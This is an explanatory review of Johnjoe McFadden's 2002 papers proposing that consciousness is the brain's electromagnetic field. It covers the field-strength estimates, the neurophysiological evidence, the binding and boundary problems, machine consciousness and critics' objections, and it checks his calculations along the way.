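# Johnjoe McFadden's 2002 papers on the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness

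## The brain's electric field and the first paper's case that it affects neurons

In 2002 Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey, published two papers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* proposing that consciousness is part of the electromagnetic field that the brain's own activity produces. In the first, *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, he estimated the strength of this field, argued that it alters the firing of neurons, and on that basis put forward the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory. In the second, *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, he replied to critics and also discussed why experience accompanies brain activity at all and whether a machine could be conscious.

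Much of the theory is philosophical, but it rests on the physiological claim that the brain's own electric field is strong enough to affect neurons. If it were not, a conscious field could not affect speech or movement, and nobody could report being conscious.

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each holds a voltage across its membrane, which is about 5 nanometres thick. Signals from other neurons, arriving mainly at contacts called synapses, raise or lower this voltage. When it reaches the firing threshold, the neuron sends an impulse. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectode array recordings*, the impulse measures tens of millivolts (mV) inside the cell but tens to hundreds of microvolts (µV) in the fluid outside, and lasts about 2 milliseconds or less.

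The currents that cross neuronal membranes also flow through the surrounding fluid and create voltage differences there. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch review the recordings that detect them in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*. An electroencephalogram (EEG) is recorded by electrodes on the scalp, and a local field potential by a microelectrode in the brain tissue. The local field potential is typically about ten times larger because, as *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* explains, brain tissue and skull weaken the signal before it reaches the scalp. The strength of an electric field is the voltage difference per unit of distance, so 1 millivolt over 1 millimetre is 1 volt per metre (V/m).

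The binding problem draws people to field theories. Neurons in separate parts of the cortex process an apple's colour, shape and movement, yet the person looking at it sees one apple. Nothing in the anatomy obviously combines this information, whereas fields from many sources combine at every point in space.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Karl Popper, in a 1993 discussion with Lindahl and Århem, suggested that consciousness might be a kind of force field that spans the brain and unites the information scattered among its neurons. Lindahl and Århem developed the idea in 1994, as did the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. McFadden points out that they did not think the field was any known physical one, which left its nature mysterious. He proposed instead that it was the brain's electromagnetic field, which physiologists had been recording for a century.

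He did so first in a book, *Quantum Evolution* (2000), where he called it the conscious electromagnetic field, or "cem", theory. He added the "i", for information, in 2002. Susan Pockett, working in Auckland, had reached a similar view independently. In *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000), she identified consciousness with certain patterns in space and time in the electromagnetic field. She signed her preface in December 1999, and McFadden reports in the second paper that she had tried to publish an account of the theory as early as 1995.

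Experiments on synchronous firing, in which many neurons fire in step, prompted the theory. Kreiter and Singer (1996), in *Stimulus-Dependent Synchronization of Neuronal Responses in the Visual Cortex*, recorded from two sites in area MT, a motion-sensitive region of the monkey's visual cortex. The cells at the two sites covered overlapping parts of the visual scene but preferred different directions of movement. When a single moving bar activated both sites, the cells could fire in synchrony. When two bars activated them, each moving in one site's preferred direction, synchrony was absent or much rarer. Control experiments showed that the difference was not explained by the strength of the response, the mere presence of two stimuli or the orientation of the bars.

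Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, studied awake cats that had had a squint from an early age. Such cats perceive the signals from their two eyes alternately, so the researchers could show each eye a different image and have the cat perceive only one at a time. Synchrony rose among neurons responding to the perceived image and fell among those responding to the suppressed one, while firing rates stayed the same.

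McFadden concluded that awareness correlates with synchrony rather than with firing itself. The cat experiment supports this better than the monkey experiment does. Kreiter and Singer compared one stimulus with two, and their abstract reports no measure of what the monkeys were aware of. McFadden interpreted the synchrony as having "encoded" an awareness of the bars as one object. The cats did differ in what they perceived, but McFadden went further than the reported fall in synchrony when he said that neurons fired randomly once awareness was lost.

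McFadden then asked how the brain could use or even detect synchrony, and offered the field as the answer. A more ordinary answer is that impulses add up more at a shared target's synapses when they arrive together than when they are spread out in time. Kreiter and Singer's own suggestion, that synchrony raises the joint saliency of the responses to one object, needs no field either. It was also uncertain at the time whether synchrony did anything. The first paper cites an experiment in insects in which the drug picrotoxin disrupted synchronous firing and made similar scents harder to tell apart, but McFadden wrote in 2013, in *The CEMI Field Theory: Closing the Loop*, that there had been no direct evidence of a function when the field theories first appeared.

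### How strong the field is

No one can calculate the field at a given point in the brain without knowing the position and activity of every structure nearby, so McFadden relies on measurements. Scalp EEG fluctuates by tens of microvolts. Electrodes implanted in patients' brains record several hundred microvolts, up to about a millivolt. Implanted electrodes have measured fields of up to about 20 V/m in the neocortex of experimental animals. Researchers have measured 50–100 V/m in living slices of hippocampus, particularly during seizure activity. He adds that electrodes spaced about a millimetre apart probably miss steeper gradients over shorter distances.

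From these measurements McFadden concluded that the human and animal brain contains a field of up to several tens of volts per metre. For humans this is an extrapolation, because every figure in volts per metre comes from animals. The recordings from patients are voltages between electrodes usually 40 mm apart, which show little about the local field. The figure of "several tens" also depends on the brain slices, since the highest figure from living cortex was 20 V/m.

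Walter Freeman measured a far weaker field in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. When rabbits and cats smelled something, he recorded bursts of about 100 µV across electrodes 0.5 mm apart, which is a field of about 0.2 V/m. The spatial pattern of amplitude over the surface of the bulb reflected the identity of the odour, and it changed when the animal learned to associate the odour with a reward or other reinforcement. McFadden relies on this work as evidence that the field carries perceptual meaning.

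He also simplified the source of the field by considering only the firing of neurons and leaving out other movements of ions. According to *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI*, scalp EEG mainly reflects slow synaptic potentials in parallel rows of pyramidal cells, the elongated cells of the cortex. The omission matters less because neurons that fire in step also deliver their synaptic signals in step. But since the recorded field mainly reflects synaptic potentials, it is a poor guide to the firing of the cells beneath the electrode.

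### From the tissue to the membrane

A neuron responds to the voltage across its membrane, so the field in the tissue has to be converted. At the low frequencies of brain waves the membrane resists current far more than the fluid on either side, and most of the voltage drop therefore falls across it. McFadden takes from earlier work a magnification of about 3,000. For the highest field in living cortex this gives

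20 V/m × 3,000 × 5 nm = 0.0003 V = 0.3 mV.

The first paper puts the voltage that the brain's field induces across a neuron's membrane at "up to several millivolts". It correctly gives the field inside the membrane as several tens of thousands of volts per metre, but across the membrane's 5 nm thickness such a field yields a few tenths of a millivolt. Reaching 3 mV would require a tissue field of 200 V/m, twice the highest value that McFadden cites. The second paper gives a range of several microvolts to about one millivolt, which is consistent with this calculation, though McFadden presents it as the first paper's result.

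The larger figure may still be nearer the truth for some cells. A magnification of 3,000 over a 5 nm membrane amounts to collecting the voltage drop along 15 micrometres of tissue, roughly the size of a cell body. A pyramidal cell is much longer, and the first paper notes in passing that elongated cells lying along the field could show a greater effect. Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, use the approximation

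voltage shift = λ × E × cos θ,

where E is the field, θ the angle between the field and the cell, and λ an effective length for the cell. They put the shift at about 0.1–0.2 mV for each volt per metre, which corresponds to a λ of 0.1–0.2 mm. On that conversion 20 V/m moves the membrane by 2–4 mV, out of the roughly 20 mV that separate a resting neuron from its threshold. The first paper's "several millivolts" is thus a plausible value for well-aligned pyramidal cells, reached by a calculation that does not produce it.

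| Field in the tissue | Where it occurs | Membrane voltage with the factor of 3,000 | Membrane voltage at 0.1–0.2 mV per V/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 V/m | Hippocampal slices, highest value | 1.5 mV | 10–20 mV |
| 50 V/m | Hippocampal slices, lower end of the range | 0.75 mV | 5–10 mV |
| 20 V/m | Animal neocortex, highest value | 0.3 mV | 2–4 mV |
| 0.2 V/m | Olfactory bulb during smelling | 3 µV | 20–40 µV |

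The choice of conversion matters most in the bottom row. Heat makes the membrane voltage fluctuate, and a signal smaller than these fluctuations is hard to detect. McFadden takes the thermal noise between 1 and 100 Hz to be 2,600 V/m, or 13 µV across the membrane. With his factor of 3,000, a tissue field must be stronger than about 0.9 V/m to exceed that noise. Freeman's 0.2 V/m is too weak, but McFadden does not make this calculation in the first paper. With the conversion that Ruffini and colleagues use, the same field exceeds the thermal noise, but the voltage change it produces is still 500 to 1,000 times smaller than the gap between rest and threshold. Thermal noise is also a lenient standard, because the constant arrival of synaptic signals makes the membrane voltage fluctuate as well.

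McFadden's case relies on neurons already close to their firing threshold, which need very little to fire, so the field does not have to fire a resting neuron. He cites evidence that voltage changes of less than a millivolt modulate firing, and that the opening of a single ion channel, a protein pore in the membrane, may trigger an impulse. In the second paper he estimates that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is receptive to the field at any moment, because membrane voltages range over about 130 mV and the field shifts them by at most 1 mV. He calls this estimate very crude, and it assumes that the neurons' voltages are spread evenly over the whole range. With a shift of 0.3 mV instead of 1 mV, the share drops to about one in 430.

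To estimate how far one neuron's influence extends, McFadden used Edward Vigmond's computer model of the electrical activity of pyramidal cells. In the model, an impulse in one cell induces a voltage in its neighbours that declines roughly with distance. Vigmond told him that this voltage exceeds the thermal noise within 73–77 micrometres. Cortex holds about 10,000 neurons per square millimetre in a plane, so a circle of that radius contains 167 to 186 of them, which McFadden rounds to 200. He regards the radius as an underestimate, since peak voltages across the membrane in the model are almost ten times those inside the cell. Whether a voltage above the noise changes a neighbour's firing depends on how close the neighbour already was to threshold and on how it lies in the field.

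Synchrony then enlarges the effect. The field at any point is the vector sum of the contributions from all sources. If N similar neurons each contribute a field of size *a* at some point and act in phase, the total is N × *a*. If their timing is random, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving about √N × *a*. With 10,000 neurons, the synchronous field is about a hundred times the random one. McFadden treats the random field as zero, which is a close approximation for large groups. The neurons must also lie parallel, as pyramidal cells in the layers of the cortex do; otherwise their fields cancel even when the neurons are synchronized.

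McFadden then says that synchronous clusters will influence "many millions" of neurons, but he gives no calculation for this. He cites the finding that EEG rhythms can be synchronised between electrodes 40 mm apart. This indicates that distant neurons are active in synchrony, which synaptic connections can bring about. It does not establish that the field of one cluster reaches the other strongly enough to affect it. Ruffini and colleagues estimate that a coherent patch of cortex of a few square centimetres produces sizeable fields at least a few millimetres away.

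For fields below the noise, the first paper mentions three possible mechanisms. In stochastic resonance, random noise carries a weak signal across a threshold it could not reach alone. This happens more often when the signal is also pushing toward the threshold, so the timing of the crossings follows the signal. In averaging, many cells receive the same weak signal but have independent noise, so pooling n cells reduces the noise by a factor of √n. About 19 cells would be enough to reduce 13 µV of noise to the level of Freeman's 3 µV signal. At 0.1 mV/m, the weakest field for which McFadden invokes averaging, the same calculation gives some 75 million cells. The third possible mechanism is a chemical reaction sensitive to magnetic fields. These mechanisms are real or conceivable, but the first paper cites no experiment in which any of them enables neurons to detect the brain's own field.

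### The evidence that fields alter firing

Physiologists had been looking for such effects since the 1930s. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, credit Katz and Schmitt with the first systematic evidence that activity in one nerve fibre influences its neighbour. When neurons influence one another through the electric field between them, without synapses, it is called ephaptic coupling. The name comes from Angelique Arvanitaki, who studied pairs of touching axons. *Neuron matters*, a review of brain stimulation, identifies the Mauthner cell of the goldfish as the first clear case.

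The first paper does not discuss a well-known negative result. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues placed gold foil and metal pins in the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt any electric field there. The animals' vision did not suffer, and Lashley's group concluded that field effects were not important in cerebral integration. Hunt and MacIver, who favour field theories of consciousness, reply that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface could not have abolished them. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as decisive, but a considerable local disturbance of the field still made no visible difference.

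The strongest evidence available in 2002 that electric fields affect neurons came from brain slices, in which experimenters can set the field and observe the neurons directly. McFadden cites findings that fields of 10–20 V/m changed the firing of two cell types in the turtle cerebellum and of neurons in the guinea pig hippocampus. In slices of rat hippocampus, fields of only 5–10 V/m suppressed epilepsy-like activity. These strengths fall within the range recorded in living cortex, so the brain's own field is strong enough at its peaks to affect neurons.

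He also reports responses to far weaker electric fields: a hippocampal rhythm in living rats changed when the induced field was 0.1 mV/m, and a mollusc neuron responded to magnetic fields as weak as the Earth's, which induced 0.26 mV/m. With the factor of 3,000, a field of 0.1 mV/m produces 1.5 billionths of a volt across the membrane, and the thermal noise is nearly 9,000 times larger. Both experiments used magnetic fields. If the animals detected the magnetic field itself, by the kind of chemistry McFadden mentions, the experiments don't show how neurons respond to electric fields.

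For evidence in humans, McFadden turns to transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A current through a coil on the scalp creates a changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the cortex. Depending on the site and settings, TMS can alter reaction times, produce flashes of light, suppress visual perception, arrest speech or change mood. Modelling studies put the induced field at 50–130 V/m for a four-coil arrangement and 20–150 V/m for a figure-of-eight coil. McFadden says such values are typical of fields that arise "during normal and pathological brain activity". Since TMS changes behaviour, he argues, the brain's own field must similarly influence what neurons compute. He then adds evidence from weaker fields and calls the conclusion "inescapable".

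This reasoning is partly sound. A voltage-gated ion channel responds to the voltage across its own membrane, whatever produced it, so if an applied field of a given strength, direction and duration shifts a neuron's firing, an identical endogenous field will do the same. But TMS and endogenous fields differ. The weakest TMS fields, at 20 V/m, only match the strongest fields in living cortex. The fuller overlap, at 50–100 V/m, comes from slices, chiefly in seizures, and the phrase "normal and pathological" obscures this distinction. TMS also imposes a brief field on a broad stretch of cortex at once, whereas the endogenous field, by McFadden's own account, can reverse its sign within a few hundred micrometres. Finally, a pulse that stops someone speaking has disrupted the brain, which is weak evidence that milder fields contribute to its normal function.

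Jefferys's 1995 review *Nonsynaptic Modulation of Neuronal Activity in the Brain*, which the first paper cites for its field strengths, distinguishes normal from pathological activity more sharply than McFadden does. Jefferys agreed that both endogenous and applied fields above a few volts per metre alter excitability. But he judged that fields, together with shifts in the ions outside cells, probably have "modest effects" in normal activity and a significant impact in epileptic seizures, which they can sustain even without synaptic transmission.

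The slice experiments therefore support a limited version of the conclusion, that where the field approaches its peak strength, it changes the chance of firing in some neurons already near threshold. For the field to carry a percept into speech or action, as McFadden proposes, it must also have an orderly effect during ordinary perception. But the field in which he finds perceptual information, recorded by Freeman in the olfactory system, is a hundred times weaker than the 20 V/m on which his argument that the field affects neurons depends.

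## What the theory says consciousness is, and which machines could have it

If the brain's electromagnetic field affects neurons, it can carry information from one group of cells to another. In McFadden's cemi theory, neurons hold information in separate impulses, and the field pools and integrates it. He defines consciousness as the part of this pooled information that is transmitted to motor neurons and can therefore communicate "its state to the outside world". The second paper repeats the definition almost word for word but replaces "transmitted" with "downloaded", his term for the transfer of information from the field back to neurons by changing their chance of firing.

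McFadden includes the download condition partly to exclude excess information. He estimates that cortical impulses put about 10¹² bits per second into the field, while conscious thinking uses about 40. Anyone who equates consciousness with the whole field has to explain why people are unaware of nearly everything in it. He also argues that nobody could report a field that had no effects, and that natural selection could not have shaped such a field.

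McFadden's figures do not fully account for the reduction. He considers one neuron in a hundred receptive to the field. If only those neurons take up its information, 10¹⁰ bits per second remain, which is still 250 million times too many. The rest of the reduction has to come from counting only the neurons that lead to action or memory, and McFadden does not estimate how much this removes.

"Motor neurons" is also shorthand, since many of them lie outside the brain. In the second paper, McFadden says the field most likely acts on cortical neurons that initiate actions such as speech, or on those that lay down memories a person may report later. A silent thought can therefore be conscious. So can the thoughts of someone who is awake but paralysed, provided the field still acts on such neurons. Read literally, though, the requirement that consciousness can communicate with the outside world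 would exclude a patient who has permanently lost every means of communication, even if the patient's cortex were unchanged. On either reading, a pain whose field reached neither kind of neuron would not count as conscious, however severe it was. McFadden would call it awareness, because he reserves "consciousness" for awareness that can act on neurons and be reported.

### Driving and the will

To show how conscious and unconscious actions differ, McFadden describes a driver on a familiar route who thinks about the day's events while changing gear and following the road without noticing. He proposes that the neurons controlling the car have membrane voltages far from the firing threshold, so the brain's weak electromagnetic field cannot affect them. When a child appears in the road, neurons processing the unexpected sight fire in synchrony, which puts information about the child into the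 field. The new input also brings some neurons in the driving pathway close to threshold, where the field can affect whether they fire. The driver becomes aware of the child, the road and the controls, and the field now influences what the driver does.

This fits the experience that people deliberate when habit does not settle what to do. But the neurons that steer the car on an ordinary day must also cross their threshold to fire. McFadden's theory therefore requires strong synaptic input to push them across it so quickly that the field makes little difference. He offers the difference in sensitivity to the field as a testable prediction but cites no recordings of it.

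Practice can make a conscious action unconscious. Connections between neurons that fire together tend to strengthen, so if the field repeatedly influences the neurons involved in a new skill, those connections eventually produce the movement without the field.

For McFadden, the will is the experience of the field influencing motor neurons. It is a cause because the field changes what the neurons do, but it is also determined, because earlier neural activity produced every fluctuation in the field. He contrasts this with T. H. Huxley's view that consciousness is like a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. In the second paper, McFadden compares the field's role to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which had causes of its own, though the First World War might not have followed if the assassin had missed. He allows that quantum events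 may sometimes determine at random whether a neuron fires, but he does not consider this free will in the traditional sense.

### The argument from unity

McFadden places consciousness in the electromagnetic field mainly because experience is unified. He imagines presenting an apple to two separate networks, one that recognises green objects and one that recognises round ones. If experience were a property of sufficiently complex networks, one network would experience greenness and the other roundness. He then joins them with a wire, so that together they can recognise objects that are both green and round. Under a neural theory, the combined network must now have a single experience of something round and green, yet the wire has carried only one binary digit, which cannot describe either greenness or roundness. In a brain, the fields of the two networks also overlap, and McFadden argues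 that this physical link binds the colour to the shape.

In the second paper, McFadden replaces the neurons with people who signal to one another by shaking hands. Together they process a picture of the "impossible triangle", a figure that could not exist as a solid object. The network gives the correct verbal report, but nobody in it sees a triangle or is puzzled by one.

A defender of the neural view can reply that the experience belongs to the whole network, so we shouldn't expect any single neuron to have it. McFadden calls it "preposterous" that neurons could generate more awareness than a network of people, but the same difficulty applies to the field. In *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) set out what a theory must specify before anyone can apply it to machines. They point out that six numbers fully describe the field at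 any point, three for its electric part and three for its magnetic part. No point in the field contains the apple any more than a single neuron does. A pattern across many points represents the apple, and the claim that this pattern forms one experience because physics describes it as one field is a further assumption.

McFadden also gives two incompatible accounts of what the field contains. He first says that it holds "precisely the same information" as the firing patterns. Later in the first paper, he says that nobody could "reverse engineer" the firing patterns from the field because many different patterns can produce the same field, which would mean that the field holds less information than the neurons. For example, if one pair of neurons contributes 3 and 4 and another pair contributes 5 and 2, nobody could tell from the total of 7 which pair produced it.

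Which account is right depends on how finely one describes the field. Gauss's law gives the density of electric charge at any point as

ρ = ε₀ ∇·E,

where ε₀ is a constant and ∇·E measures how strongly the electric field spreads out from that point. A complete description of the field, down to the inside of every membrane, would therefore show where the charges were, and from their changes which neurons were firing. But this field is as finely divided as the neurons themselves. The smoother field that electrodes record does blend its sources, and loses information about them in the process. McFadden's argument needs a field that both blends the information and keeps all of it.

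### Where one mind ends

A field that unites one person's experience should also have a limit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, divide this boundary problem into five questions: why experience seems to have a sharp edge, why a person's experience does not sit in some smaller part of the brain, why it does not sit in a larger system such as a choir singing in time, why people cannot enter one another's minds, and what joins successive moments into one lasting self. The first question is difficult for any electromagnetic theory to answer, because fields weaken with distance but never end.

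McFadden has partial replies. In the first paper he says that the conductive fluid around the brain acts as a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that keeps out electric fields. A power-line field of 1,000 V/m produces only 40 µV/m inside the head. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that two minds should then merge if someone removed the fluid safely or connected the fields of two brains. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, adds that a conscious field must have causal power and be complex enough to encode complex computations, but he does not say how complex that is.

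McFadden's most definite answer on where the boundary lies appears in a table that Percy and colleagues prepared with his help. The boundary includes every neural network whose field is strong and synchronised enough to contribute to the brain's overall field above the local background noise. This could be measured, at least in principle, but the criterion doesn't give a sharp boundary because a field fades into noise gradually.

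Split-brain patients pose a further difficulty for the theory. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, and the patients can appear to have two separate consciousnesses, though presumably they still have one brain field. McFadden replies that the field weakens too quickly to unite the hemispheres on its own. Synchronised networks have to relay its information through the corpus callosum, so cutting the fibres traps the information on each side. Yet in the same paper he writes that "there is only ever one EM field in the brain". If nerve fibres determine whether a brain has one consciousness or two, having a single field is not enough to ensure it has only one. The wire between the green and round networks therefore matters more than his original argument allows.

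The same reply does help McFadden with another objection. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett, 2014) argues that earlier field theories, including McFadden's, implausibly imply that a person could still report an experience after someone cut all the outgoing connections from the slab of cortex that generates it, because the slab's field would reach the rest of the brain. This does not follow if field effects need neural relays to travel far.

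### Awareness as the inside of information

Even a perfectly unified field might not be accompanied by any experience. Several commentators told McFadden that his theory did not address the question of why any physical process is accompanied by experience, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem.

McFadden first considers an ordinary wire, where electrons drift at about 1 mm per second but the signal travels at nearly the speed of light. An electromagnetic wave must therefore carry the signal. In a neuron, ions move across the membrane, at right angles to the direction of the impulse. He concludes that even a single neuron's information is in its electromagnetic field, and that it is "a small step" from there to a conscious field spanning the brain.

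McFadden then takes up Chalmers's double-aspect proposal, in which information has both a physical and an experiential side. He treats these as one thing seen from two frames of reference. An outside observer sees information, but in the frame of the particles or fields that encode it, the same thing is awareness. On this view, hearing middle C is what it is like to be inside the field-encoded information that a sound has a frequency of about 256 cycles per second. He compares this to electromagnetism, where observers in relative motion can disagree about whether a field is electric or magnetic.

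McFadden distinguishes three levels of awareness:

- Discrete awareness belongs to particles. An electron or atom has awareness only of its own state, so being part of a brain gives it no more awareness than floating in soup would.
- Field awareness arises when a single field encodes something complex, such as a face. It includes the whole of that content but cannot communicate it.
- Consciousness is field awareness that can also act on neurons and be reported.

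This assumes experience more than it explains it. Chalmers treats the experiential side of information as basic, and McFadden adopts that premise when he writes that "all information possesses an awareness aspect". The comparison with physics does not fill the gap, because physicists can calculate what one observer will measure from what another has measured. For an observer moving at a low speed v, for example, the magnetic field is

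B′ = B − (v × E)/c²,

where E and B are the electric and magnetic fields in the original frame and c is the speed of light. McFadden has no corresponding rule for deriving the sound of middle C from a pattern in the brain's field. Gómez-Emilsson, in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, objects that whatever depends on a frame of reference has no inherent existence, whereas experience clearly does.

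McFadden adds to Chalmers's proposal the claim that complex experience can occur in fields but not in collections of particles. A drawback is that awareness becomes very common. Each electron has a little, and the parts of the brain's field that never reach neurons may have a great deal. McFadden criticises Pockett's theory for making consciousness a "ghost in the machine", but he uses the same phrase for these unreported parts of the field in his own theory. By 2020 he had backed away from attributing awareness to particles, saying that the idea made no sense for information encoded in a molecule of glutamate, which could be aware of nothing except itself.

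### Machines with and without a conscious field

The theory allows artificial consciousness but rules it out in ordinary computers. Engineers design computer circuits to minimise field effects, so McFadden argues that a digital machine would lack consciousness however complex it became. A supercomputer as complex as the brain might still produce fields with awareness, but those fields would not influence its computation.

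In his argument about wires, McFadden says that even a digital computer encodes information in electromagnetic waves. That is hard to reconcile with his description of the three levels, which assigns the electrons of a circuit to discrete awareness, and with his 2020 prediction that no computer that "computes solely through matter" would ever be conscious. By his own account of wires, no electronic computer computes solely through matter. He needs a narrower distinction, based on whether the fields between a machine's components change its computation beyond carrying signals along the wires.

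Chalmers had argued that the right functional organisation is enough for experience. He imagined replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. He thought it implausible that the person's experience would fade while everything functioned as before, and concluded that it would not. McFadden replies that experience would fade if the chips did not produce an integrated field. Behaviour would also change, he argues, because the field would no longer influence movement, and the resulting robot would be clearly distinguishable from a person.

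This reply avoids the difficult case, in which a designer makes each chip calculate the effect that the missing field would have had and fire accordingly. Percy and colleagues accept that a computer can simulate a field's behaviour, at least approximately, but note that field theories generally require the physical field itself for consciousness. If the simulation were good enough, the robot would behave like a person, and McFadden would have to accept that experience could disappear without any change in behaviour, which Chalmers found implausible.

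The second paper cites an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex as evidence that a machine could use its own electromagnetic fields. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. (The "field" in the name is unrelated to electromagnetism.) *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* presents the work as the first use of artificial evolution directly on the configuration of such a chip. The procedure started with random configurations and selected circuits that were better at distinguishing two tones. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit did this efficiently using only 32 of the 100 available cells. Some of these 32 had no wired path to the rest of the circuit, yet disabling them impaired its performance.

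McFadden reports that the researchers thought electromagnetic coupling between components was the most likely explanation. He thanks Thompson for comments on drafts of the paper, which makes his account somewhat more credible. But cells on a chip usually also share a power supply, through which one cell can disturb another. In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a magazine report that McFadden cites, Davidson says Thompson did not know how one circuit distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop".

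McFadden told the story differently in 2020, saying that the chip worked best at night and that the team realised it had evolved to use coupling with a radio they listened to while they worked. Coupling between the chip's own components would resemble the brain's use of its own field, whereas a radio is an outside source. Either explanation would show that selection can exploit physical effects that a designer would normally exclude, but not that the chip was conscious.

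McFadden proposes evolving a computer whose own fields influence its processing. He predicts that it would have a conscious mind. To find out whether the consciousness was in the circuits or the field, he would separate the two by having computer X generate a field and computer Y download the information in it. Under the theory, Y would be conscious and X would not.

The test requires a way to detect consciousness, a problem McFadden sets aside. It also omits the two-way exchange he emphasised in the first paper, where information passes from neurons to the field and back. He says this exchange provides the "self-referring loop" that many cognitive scientists consider essential to consciousness. In the test, information travels only from computer X to computer Y. If Y can be conscious without a loop, McFadden needs to explain how it differs from a radio receiver. He says that broadcast fields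 can communicate only the information encoded in their signal, but Y, too, receives information that another machine has encoded.

Applying the theory to a real machine would require further details. Percy and colleagues give 2–4 V/m as the field strength at which the theory predicts effects on neurons, but they warn against using that figure for other systems. The relevant test is whether a machine's fields affect the components that determine its output. The theory also lacks a specific measure of complexity. Candidates are the range of frequencies, the variety of patterns in space and the unpredictability of the signal over time. Because a very weak field might affect one component while leaving billions unaffected, Percy and colleagues conclude that this kind of consciousness should be a matter of degree unless McFadden can justify a minimum threshold.

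## How the papers were received and how McFadden answered

Press coverage of the first paper began in May 2002. Wired News quoted Bernard Baars, co-editor of the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*, who said he knew no serious researcher who believed in an electromagnetic theory of consciousness and called the idea "not really worth talking about scientifically". Baars had a rival theory, in which consciousness is a global workspace that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. Bruce MacLennan, a computer scientist whose work on computing with fields both papers cite, found the idea intriguing. Techdirt's *Our Consciousness Might Be Electromagnetic* (2002) described the idea as worth investigating further.

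In a mailing-list discussion, Max More objected that the brain's field would be only a by-product of neural activity, and Newstrom (2002) agreed that the news text was unconvincing. The first paper addresses this objection by proposing that the field changes the firing of neurons, which would make it a cause as well as a by-product.

### Power lines, phones and broadcasts

If the mind is an electromagnetic field, a power line ought to disturb it. The press release answered that the head keeps external electric fields out. A simple model supports the first paper's figure of 40 µV/m inside the head beneath a 1,000 V/m power line. For a conducting sphere in a slowly alternating field,

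E(inside) ≈ 3 × 2πf × ε₀ × E(outside) / σ,

where f is the frequency, ε₀ the electric constant and σ the conductivity of the tissue. At 60 Hz, with a conductivity of 0.25 siemens per metre, the result is 40 µV/m. That is 5,000 times weaker than the field Freeman recorded in the olfactory bulb.

Colvin (2002) forwarded an e-mail exchange in which a reader, Wes Thomas, called the press release's answer "complete nonsense", arguing that the magnetic part of a power line's field matters more and that tissue does not block it. McFadden replied that the release had specified electric fields, and that most magnetic fields in nature are static and unlikely to affect the brain. He said that changing magnetic fields do affect it, citing transcranial magnetic stimulation. Thomas had also told him to leave biophysics to biophysicists, to which McFadden answered that on this principle Pasteur would have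 gone on studying crystals.

Thomas was right about the magnetic part. A magnetic field B alternating at frequency f induces an electric field of about πfrB around a circle of radius r. B can reach about 10 microtesla beneath a high-voltage line, which at 60 Hz and a radius of 8 cm gives 0.15 mV/m, nearly four times the 40 µV/m. The induced field is still over a thousand times weaker than Freeman's field, so power lines do not refute the theory. But they make it harder for McFadden to rely on the rat experiment in which 0.1 mV/m changed a hippocampal rhythm, because if fields that weak influence the brain, power lines may too.

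McFadden notes that a mobile phone's field falls by a factor of e for each centimetre of head it crosses. But the brain's surface is only about 15 mm below the scalp, so over a fifth of the field would reach it. His argument therefore depends on his other point, that fields alternating millions or billions of times a second are unlikely to interact with slow brain waves. Yet he had earlier called it "perhaps significant" that people exposed to microwaves reacted faster in one well-controlled study.

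Other correspondents objected that if tissue shields the brain from external fields, it should also weaken the brain's own field. McFadden replied that electrodes on the scalp detect the brain's field, so it must pass through tissue, and that synchronous firing amplifies it. A more basic physical difference is that charges gather on the surface of a conductor and cancel a field applied from outside, whereas neurons drive currents through the tissue from within.

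Conscious Entities (2005), a blog, raised another objection by asking why the Earth's field is not conscious and why television broadcasts do not have minds of their own. In the second paper, McFadden had already called it "meaningless" to ask whether broadcasts are aware. But his category of field awareness covers any complex information encoded in a field, and he allows that artificial fields may encode such information. The question is therefore meaningful under his theory, and broadcasts may be aware in that sense.

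### Pockett's doubts about testing

Susan Pockett's criticisms are more serious because she accepted the central idea that consciousness is electromagnetic. Her commentary, printed in the same issue as the first paper, described three difficulties for any such theory. McFadden quotes and answers them in the second paper.

Pockett first pointed out that nobody could measure the brain's field well enough to test the theory directly. Ideally, researchers would record the pattern that accompanies a sensation, reproduce it artificially, and see whether the person had the sensation again. McFadden agreed that the theory lacked a direct test but found a flaw in the one she described. A transmitter might recreate, inside someone's head, the exact field that accompanies seeing a red apple. If the pattern alone is the experience, the experience might belong to the transmitter. The person could report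 an apple only if the field changed the firing of neurons, and her theory no longer included a mechanism for that.

This is a fair point about reports, but McFadden's version of the test would also be inconclusive. A field strong enough to produce a report would have altered the neurons, so a defender of the neural view could say that the altered neurons produced the experience. McFadden's two-computer test would avoid this problem by separating the field from the circuitry.

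### Why scalp recordings do not match experience

Pockett also objected that the patterns recorded from the scalp or the brain's surface do not match conscious sensations one to one. McFadden replied that his theory does not predict such a match, because consciousness is only the downloaded part of the field, and fewer than one neuron in a hundred can respond to it.

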